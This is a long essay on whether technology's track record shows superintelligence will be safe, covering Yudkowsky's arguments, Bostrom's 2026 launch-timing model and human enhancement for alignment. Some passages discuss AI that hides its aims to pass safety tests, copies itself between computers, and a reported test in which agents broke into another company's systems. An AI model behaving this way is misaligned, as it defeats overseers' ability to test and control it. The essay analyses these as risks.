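Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, often hears the argument that AI must be safe because past worries about coffee or overpopulation turned out to be wrong. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He says a list of false alarms would be useful only if false alarms were more common than neglected dangers, which nobody has shown.

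Alexander points out that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, any more than the coffee story shows that it is safe.

Andreessen has a better version of the argument, because he can point to the total effect of technology on living standards and needn't count individual warnings. But a good average says little about the worst case. Suppose people have introduced 300 major technologies and none has ended civilisation. If each had carried a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all would have been

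0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

An average risk as high as 1% therefore looks unlikely. But if each technology had carried a 0.5% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been 22%, so the record can't rule that out. It also can't show whether the next technology's risk will be average.

### A transhumanist who rejects the record

In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) denies that technology has made history a story of improvement. "Philippe Verdoux" was evidently an early pen name of Torres, the critic who later helped coin the term TESCREAL, because Torres lists the paper in a CV with the same journal and page numbers.

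Part of the case is that the risk of extinction is growing. Before 1945, only an asteroid or a comet seemed likely to wipe out humanity, whereas Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 23 kinds of existential risk. Verdoux calculates that the number will have grown 12 to 23 times in a century. That figure depends heavily on how Bostrom divided his list, which includes four separate entries for dangers nobody has foreseen. Verdoux also sees expert estimates of the risk rising. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction at 30% within 500 years, Bostrom put it at 25% or more, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century. But Leslie's figure amounts to only about 7% per century, so the three estimates show disagreement more than a trend.

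Verdoux next argues that technology often gets credit for solving problems it created. Kurzweil has proposed police robots too small to see, which would protect people from runaway machines of the same size. If they worked, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone invented the runaway machines, but with an expensive defence to maintain. The same reasoning applies to much AI safety research, but not to smallpox, which killed people long before industry existed.

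The third argument comes from anthropology. Kurzweil compares modern life with Europe a few centuries ago, but Mark Cohen found that Europeans of that period may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. Cohen thinks that health declined when people took up farming and that most people's health didn't recover until the twentieth century. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every invention has made life better, but a weaker one to Andreessen, whose evidence is mostly from the past 200 years.

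Verdoux nevertheless supports human enhancement and calls it "the safest unsafe passage into the future". Verdoux argues that enhancement technologies will make extinction more likely, but that giving them up would be worse because a ban would drive research to amateurs working in secret. Torres has since turned against transhumanism, but the paper shows that someone can fear technology in general and still be a transhumanist. Yudkowsky's position depends on AI being an exception, since he accepts most of technology's record, whereas Verdoux thought that genetics and nanotechnology were leading toward the same danger.

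### Three reasons to expect an exception

Yudkowsky's first reason is that people would get no second try. Thalidomide shows how much the usual process depends on a second try. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had postponed its decision. Gieringer thinks this was largely luck. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger, so the FDA might well have approved thalidomide if reports hadn't arrived from Europe, where people had taken the drug first. No country could try out a superintelligence and leave the others to learn from the result.

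Yudkowsky recalls Pournelle's warning that someone who is careless about sealing a pressure suit in space dies the first time. One of his readers replied that a well-designed suit would be hard to seal carelessly. Alignment researchers want to build AI that is similarly resistant to careless mistakes. But engineers can test a suit in a vacuum chamber on the ground and let the air back in if it leaks. Yudkowsky doubts that experiments on weak AI systems can reveal a powerful system's flaws as safely and reliably.

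The second reason is that a superintelligence might plan against the people testing it. An AI that knew it was being tested might behave better than it otherwise would, which a drug can't do. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Bacteria are a partial precedent, since they evolve resistance and doctors keep needing new antibiotics. But bacteria adapt without planning and don't deliberately hide their resistance during tests.

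Human carelessness would help an AI that was planning against people. The reviewer in The Argument doubts that anyone would follow even a brilliant scheme for containing a superintelligence, since people all over the world already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it. All this assumes that the AI has aims of its own to protect, and an AI built only to answer questions might not have any.

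Yudkowsky's third reason is that attack may outrun defence. In the nanotechnology debate, he said this had happened in 1945, with the arrival of nuclear weapons. A reader later calculated that a machine copying itself every six minutes would become about a thousand machines in an hour and a billion in three, leaving no time to pass a law. An AI copying itself from computer to computer would reach a limit sooner, because each copy would need powerful hardware.

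Defence sometimes works. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and fear of retaliation has so far prevented nuclear war, even though no defence could block a nuclear attack. Luck may also have helped. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half. Fear of retaliation would also do little to restrain an AI that had no cities to lose.

Each of these features has some precedent. A nuclear war might allow no second try, bacteria adapt to medicine, and attackers have often had the advantage. But a technology with all three at once would be new, and the features reinforce one another, because an opponent that plans can wait until its first attack would be decisive. This is a good reason not to treat superintelligence as an average technology, but it doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain. That conclusion also depends on Yudkowsky's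 claim that training would give the machine the wrong goals.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* credits Yudkowsky with a saying about people who misuse technology, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name "Moore's law for mad science" is a joke about Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep doubling.

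Very high IQs are so rare that even a fall of one point at a time would quickly increase the number of people above the threshold. Suppose the threshold today is 160. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, which would put roughly 250,000 of the world's eight billion people above 160. Thirty years later the threshold would be 140, and about 31 million people would exceed it. If one in a million of them wanted to destroy the world, the expected number of dangerous people would rise from 0.25 to 31.

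The rule isn't based on measurement, since nobody has destroyed the world and so nobody knows what IQ it takes. Intelligence also isn't the only obstacle. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2015) thought he could learn on the internet how to build a nuclear bomb but would have no way to get the materials. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Verdoux quotes, feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove this obstacle because they wouldn't need rare materials or large facilities. The rule also leaves out improvements in defence.

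Even if the rule is roughly right, it applies to any technology that puts great power in the hands of a few people, so it doesn't show that AI is unique. AI matters here mainly because it might give novices the skills of experts. Researchers can test that possibility now, without waiting for a superintelligence.

### The evidence of 2026

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory and randomly chose which of them could use AI models. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that reading an AI's instructions doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and AI has improved a great deal since the mid-2025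 models it used, so the result is weaker evidence about what a novice could do today.

Other evidence from the year was more worrying. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. The following month, OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

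Both events could give More some comfort. The break-in was survivable and people could investigate it, and OpenAI found a fault before releasing the model, which is how engineers made electricity safe. Yudkowsky could answer that AI systems did things their makers hadn't intended, that one of the best-funded companies in the world couldn't reliably train a model to behave the way the company wanted, and that a test catches only the faults a system fails to hide. Both readings are reasonable. The events are strong evidence that alignment remains unsolved, but little evidence about whether people could recover from a failure by a much more capable system.

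AI also has real benefits. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI caused no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could have been due to chance.

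The trial supports the ordinary record of technology, since banning such systems out of caution would leave cancers undetected. It provides almost no evidence about superintelligence, because a program that reads X-rays doesn't need to plan or act in the world. Yudkowsky can welcome the trial without changing his mind. It counts against his position only if governments would have to give up tools like this one to stop superintelligence.

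### What would count against each side

Both arguments imply observations that should weaken them.

| Subject | Should weaken trust in the record | Should weaken the case for an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Models that passed every safety test turn out to have been hiding their aims | Researchers learn to read a model's aims directly, and their readings stay accurate as models get stronger |
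| Accidents | Accidents grow with each generation, and old faults return after repair | Accidents stay small, and repairs developed on weak models still work on much stronger ones |
| Misuse | Novices with AI help perform like trained biologists | New trials with the latest models still find no difference |
| Speed | An AI goes from human level to far beyond it before anyone can react | Human-level AI improves slowly for years, leaving time to correct mistakes |

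People on either side can avoid this kind of test by counting only the evidence that suits them. Suppose someone puts the chance that superintelligence would be fatal at 60% and thinks the next model is as likely to pass its alignment tests as to fail them. If a failure would raise the estimate to 70%, a pass must lower it to 50%, because the estimates people expect to hold later have to average out to the one they hold now:

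0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.

Yudkowsky could say that a pass means little, since a dangerous system might pretend to be safe. He would then need to explain why a failure means much more, perhaps because a system rarely pretends to be worse than it is. That is a fair explanation, but it only makes a pass weaker evidence than a failure, so a long run of passes should still shift his view somewhat. Similarly, if More treats every accident that people survive as proof that they can learn from accidents, no warning short of extinction could change his mind. He needs to decide beforehand how bad a survivable accident would have to be to count against his view.

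## What delay costs the people now alive

Anyone who dies before a safer superintelligence is built loses whatever it would have given them, so two people who agree on exactly how dangerous a superintelligence would be could still disagree about how long to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom conceded that on a person-affecting view these losses are a reason to give weight to speed.

Twenty-three years later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) worked out when people should launch a superintelligence if only the interests of those alive today count. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by pointing out that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. (Max More had made a similar reply in the January debate.) Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it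 to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation and will certainly die without it.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a safe superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

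Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses yearly death rates and the quality of life. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so launching is better when

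x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. The length of life matters more. If a superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, though it would rise to 67% if life were also twice as good.

These are averages, and they assume that everyone gets the treatment. Some readers doubted that everyone would in comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and one suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. Suppose one person in ten got the treatment. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, which still gives a threshold of 77%. But the other nine would gain no extra years, so even a small risk would leave them worse off.

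### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year. If it starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate k, then after t years it is p = p₀e⁻ᵏᵗ. A person's expected remaining years of life are then

E = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

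To find the best date, compare launching now with waiting a little longer. For each year of waiting, a person gains a year of ordinary life, and the risk falls by about k × p. But there is also a chance of m₀ that the person dies first and misses a launch worth (1 − p)/m₁ years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

1 + k × p / m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁.

Rearranging this shows that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

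p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

This agrees with the solution in Bostrom's appendix. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes

ln(0.50 / 0.194) / 0.1 ≈ 9.5 years

to fall that far. Bostrom gets 9.4 years because he has the risk fall by exactly 10% a year, which is a slightly faster continuous rate of 0.105.

When the risk is 50%, another year of research lowers it by about five percentage points. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but because the launch had only an even chance of going well, this is equivalent to losing 1.25 points. When the risk is 10%, another year lowers it by only one point, and the chance of dying is equivalent to losing 2.25. Waiting the full 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait.

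The next table shows some of Bostrom's results. The delays are in years unless marked otherwise.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
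| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If research advances quickly, it soon finishes most of the work, and if it barely advances, waiting achieves little. The results favour speed less than the 97% figure suggests. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects steady progress should want a nine-year delay, even if their only aim is to live longer.

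The model probably also overstates the harm of waiting. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold falls to about 6% and the wait grows to nearly 20 years. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise, but still well above nine years.

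### Discounting and the fear of losing everything

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about distant benefits. This greatly reduces the value of living for 1,400 years, and the threshold in the simple choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. But discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want that improvement sooner.

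Bostrom then allows for the possibility that extra years become less valuable as people get more of them. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses a standard formula in which a life's value is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is worth only 0.83 times the life a person already has, and they should refuse it.

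The next table shows the best delay, in years, when the risk starts at 50%. The last column combines all three changes.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | The same, with extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 | Launch now | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
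| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The results in the 10% row vary by less than five years, but those in the 1% row range from launching immediately to waiting almost three decades. The speed of safety research, which nobody knows, therefore matters a great deal. Much of the risk also remains after the delays. With 10% progress and all three changes, it would still be about 21% at launch.

The formula's allowance for caution is fairly mild. A person who follows it would refuse a coin toss between death and twice as much life. But under the formula a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so without discounting the same person would accept a 93% risk of death to get it. Health economists estimated the formula from people's choices about length of life, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of 1,400 years.

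### Who gains from an early launch

People of different ages should want different launch dates. An 80-year-old who expects to live another eight years has a death rate of about 1/8. If the risk is falling by 10% a year, this gives a threshold of 54%, so that person should want to launch immediately at a risk of 50%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, and so loses almost nothing by waiting for now.

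Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. He concludes that giving priority to the worst off, as many moral theories do, would usually favour an earlier date. A possible exception is the view that about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

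His argument from priority is incomplete because it concerns how much people would gain, not whether they want to take the risk. A poor farmer of 25 might have a lot to gain from superintelligence and still not want anyone to risk her children's lives for it.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the time before anyone has AGI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%.

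If time spent with the real system is so much more useful, it can make sense to reach it sooner. Suppose AGI would normally be five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and would fall by only 5% a year until then. The best plan would be to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

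Much of this advice assumes that the burst of progress will happen. Yudkowsky doubts that people can safely learn what they need from a system that may be cleverer than they are. Bostrom also models safety tests, in which a system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 95% of the time. But a system that was dangerous because it could deceive people might pass.

The pause may also be hard to achieve. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading company gives up some of its lead, since that requires no new government powers. But he estimates that lead at a few months. Even if the burst of progress happened, a risk that started at 50% would still be about 26% after 1.3 years, so the company would have to launch at a higher risk than that or let a competitor overtake it.

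### Whether 97% is an acceptable risk

A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. One reader who drew this comparison thought almost everyone would find the second option horrible. The first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

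In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing randomly chosen people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same.

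His reply is right about what the calculation shows, but the paper's wording encourages the misunderstanding. The table containing the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

### Children, strangers and consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world to carry on, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss love for relatives in the paper. He expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, and that AI might help people understand the world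 better than they do now.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, made the stronger objection that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality. He also said that almost all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, yet there is little wrong with this if only the welfare of existing people counts. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care much more about present citizens than future ones, and often leave later generations with large debts.

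Both of them have a point, since people can care about future generations without caring about them as much as they care about themselves. The reader who corrected the table worked out how far a modest concern for the future would change the results. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who cares only about living longer would launch after eight months and could expect about 1,120 years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations would wait about 11 years. By then the risk of extinction would have fallen from nearly 19% to about 6%. Under the same assumption, every delay in Bostrom's first set of results became at least four years, so a small departure from a pure person-affecting view is enough to remove the case for launching immediately.

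In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of death for a chance of living to 1,000. If Bostrom's supporters replied that people misunderstand their own interests, Häggström would consider that a particularly dangerous kind of paternalism.

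The comparison with surgery has a serious weakness. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and its failure kills only the patient, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk, including people who had said no. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision, but that it is useful to work out the risks and benefits first, whoever ends up deciding. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result.

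Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, because he can tell critics of the case for speed that it was only an exercise, while everyone else remembers the surgery comparison and the slogan. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in this way. The evidence so far is mixed. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) began its quotation with the surgery comparison but included the next sentence, on the paper's person-affecting stance. In his conclusion, however, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that condition in the same sentence. He was clearer in the comments, where he wrote that he would not argue that the stance is correct or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision.

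### When the benefit is money

Most economic work on this trade-off takes the impersonal view. In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow faster, but only by accepting a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who must choose when to stop. That choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

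An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

10% > 1% × v, which means v < 10.

Suppose v is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need money less. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, v reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If the value of an extra pound instead falls with the square of income, v reaches 10 after about four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%.

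Jones found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. This fits Bostrom's results, because a rich person may have little use for more money but still want another century of life. The case for accepting a large risk is therefore much stronger for people who share the transhumanist hope of very long lives than for people who expect AI to bring only wealth, even if both care equally little about future generations.

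The danger in Jones's model lasts as long as people keep using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can instead reduce the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Their result applies when all technology speeds up equally, and they exclude cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. A race to build superintelligence could be such a case, since it speeds up one dangerous technology and leaves less time for safety work.

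### The same facts and two dates

Two transhumanists might agree on every fact. They put the risk from superintelligence at 50% today and expect it to fall by 10% a year. They also think other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity, and that a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers and cure ageing.

The first counts only people now alive. On Bostrom's assumptions, she wants to launch after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%.

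The second also counts future generations, so he follows Bostrom's reasoning of 2003 and tries only to make extinction as unlikely as possible. If q is the yearly risk from other dangers, waiting helps him while k × p is greater than q × (1 − p), so he stops waiting when

p = q / (k + q) ≈ 1%.

That takes about 38 years. His formula has nearly the same form as hers, but she counts every death during the wait as a loss, while he counts only the chance that everyone dies.

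For the first nine years they would both oppose a launch. For the next 29 years they would disagree, and a discovery about AI could settle the argument only if it changed the estimates they share. She could point out that, at Bostrom's death rate, about 60% of the people now alive would die before his launch date. He could reply that launching on her date carries a 19% chance that nobody will ever live again.

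Slower ageing would bring them closer together. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, she would wait about 15 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 10%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, and he told his readers that progress in cryonics or, better still, longevity medicine would have the same effect. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such progress is without superintelligence. The complaint is fair because people lose less by waiting with each year that medicine adds to their lives.

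## Whether smarter humans could make superintelligence safe, and in time

A long delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can do this, so they want some people to become smarter first. Yudkowsky has wanted to raise human intelligence since he was a child, and doing so is now also part of his plan for keeping everyone alive.

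### Knowing when an idea is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them, but that people are nowhere near a solution and can't reliably tell whether they have one. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists. Lead can be turned into gold by knocking particles out of the nuclei of its atoms, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference between knowing how to do this and having an attractive theory about it, and they went on expecting to succeed. They lost little besides time and money, whereas a similar mistake about a superintelligence could kill everyone.

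Many AI researchers hope to have AI systems solve the problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers have failed to solve would be smart enough to be dangerous. Its makers also couldn't train it on correct solutions, because they don't have any, and they couldn't judge whether its proposals were safe.

Smarter humans would avoid part of this difficulty. They would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the smartest people alive already share most people's basic concern for others. An AI may talk like a person without having those emotions or that concern.

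Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People somewhat more capable might notice when they were making excuses for a favourite theory. They would still make many mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

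The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. Isaac Newton was among the most intelligent people who ever lived, and he spent decades on alchemy. Einstein devoted much of his later life to a unified theory of physics that never worked. Great intelligence helped both men find true ideas but didn't reliably keep them from pursuing false ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that better judgement appears only at slightly higher levels of intelligence, but nobody has met a person that intelligent, so there is no evidence either way.

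Feedback also improves judgement. Most weather forecasters aren't geniuses, but they are good at knowing how confident to be, helped by finding out every day whether it rained. Alignment researchers get no such feedback about superintelligence. They could partly make up for this by paying independent teams to find faults in every proposal, which requires no advances in biology and would be useful whether or not anyone becomes smarter.

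Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure their plan to have enhanced humans solve alignment would work. They call it the most promising of several approaches that don't rely on AI, and think all of them deserve investment. They also say governments must first halt the race to superintelligence. Even a large group of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and couldn't do it while racing against companies that ignored the problem.

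### Whether an IQ of 200 would be enough

Sceptics ask why somebody with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine with an IQ of 2,000, when someone with an IQ of 80 couldn't control a person with an IQ of 200. (IQ compares people with one another, so 2,000 has no exact meaning, but the gap could be that large in spirit.)

Defenders of the plan answer that the enhanced researchers would design the machine to have the right goals, so nobody would have to control it. A mediocre chess player can write a program that beats every grandmaster and be sure it will try to win, because the programmer wrote that goal into the code. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly want researchers to build a superintelligence from parts they understand, whereas companies now produce their systems through training and find out afterwards what they have made.

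This answers the objection about control, but designers would still face the hard problem of specifying the machine's goals. Nobody can yet define "act in humanity's interests" as precisely as winning at chess. The designers would also need to know that the goals would survive as the machine improved itself. Greater intelligence should help with both tasks, though it is hard to say how much would be enough.

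Other critics think people are already smart enough to solve alignment. The field is young and has had few researchers and little money for most of its existence, and the problem may be no harder than those in physics or machine learning. If so, patience and funding would do more good than genetic engineering. The disagreement is partly about whether the work can be divided among many people. Ordinary researchers can share the work of mapping genes, but adding more of them may not help with a proof that one person has to hold in mind all at once.

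### Cleverness without kindness

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer without making them morally better would raise the risk of catastrophe. John Harris, a philosopher who disagrees with them, lists their main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They hold that it is much easier to do great harm than equal good. A bomber can kill more people in a second than a surgeon saves in a career. Scientific progress gives the power to do such harm to ever smaller groups, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Very few people want to kill millions, but among billions there are bound to be some.

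Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent disaster. They therefore want scientists to look for genetic and other biological ways to improve people's morals.

Harris doubts that anyone can separate cognitive from moral improvement, because behaving well depends largely on understanding what one's actions will do. He also thinks that greater intelligence is humanity's best defence against disaster, according to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate. Carter and Gordon (2014) similarly argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that a mind can't flourish intellectually without certain moral goods. These replies are persuasive about harm caused by ordinary thoughtlessness, but less so about deliberate harm, since a clever poisoner understands exactly what the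 poison will do.

Another reply is that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would delay moral enhancement too. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that the faster science Persson and Savulescu fear may be what makes large moral improvements possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that holding back cognitive enhancement threatens moral enhancement. This is a good objection to a blanket delay, but people would still have to survive the period between the rise in intelligence and the improvement in morals.

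The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* notes that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. International conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. But the hydrogen bomb was also developed during the 70 years of IQ gains. Persson and Savulescu worry about a few unusual people with extraordinary weapons, and that danger can grow even while averages improve.

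Their objection applies more to enhancing whole populations than to enhancing a research team. Suppose one person in 10,000 would commit mass murder if it were easy. Among ten million enhanced people there would be about 1,000 such people. In a team of 1,000, the chance of having even one would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

A careful employer could reduce that further by choosing people with a long record of kindness. But one bad member of a team building a superintelligence could do far more harm than one bad member of the public.

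Enhancement could also go wrong even if everyone involved meant well. The abilities that would help someone align a superintelligence would also help someone build a dangerous one, and if alignment is far behind AI development, speeding up both would only make the danger arrive sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem only because they want AI development to stop before the enhanced researchers start work.

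They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think the danger is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. Any team that knew how to align a superintelligence could align it with the team's own wishes, so ordinary researchers would pose this danger too. Enhancement adds the problem that the officials supervising the team might not understand its work. Rival governments could each appoint enhanced scientists to check the design, but then several governments would have people who knew how to build a superintelligence.

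Methods that begin with embryos also depend on the children choosing to work on alignment. A girl whose parents selected her for that purpose might prefer to play the cello, and she would have every right to. If 5% of 1,000 such children chose alignment, the project would gain 50 researchers.

### Why evolution hasn't already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) recommend asking why people haven't already evolved any proposed enhancement. Evolution has had a very long time to adjust the brain, and doctors often fail even to repair it.

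Bostrom and Sandberg think there are three kinds of good answer to this question. One is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborn babies. For hunter-gatherers who often went hungry, a brain that needed more food could have been fatal, but most people in rich countries today could easily eat a little more. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, a limit that caesarean sections have partly removed.

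Another explanation is that people want something evolution didn't favour. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more descendants, so it would have eliminated a gene that made someone a brilliant mathematician with no interest in children. The third is that evolution couldn't produce what people want, because it can only modify what already exists, through small changes that are useful at each stage, whereas an engineer can add a new part.

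Some popular enhancements don't pass this test so easily. Caffeine and the drug modafinil keep people awake, which might do harm that isn't obvious at first, because sleep has functions that scientists understand poorly. If sleep only saved energy, well-fed people could safely do with less of it.

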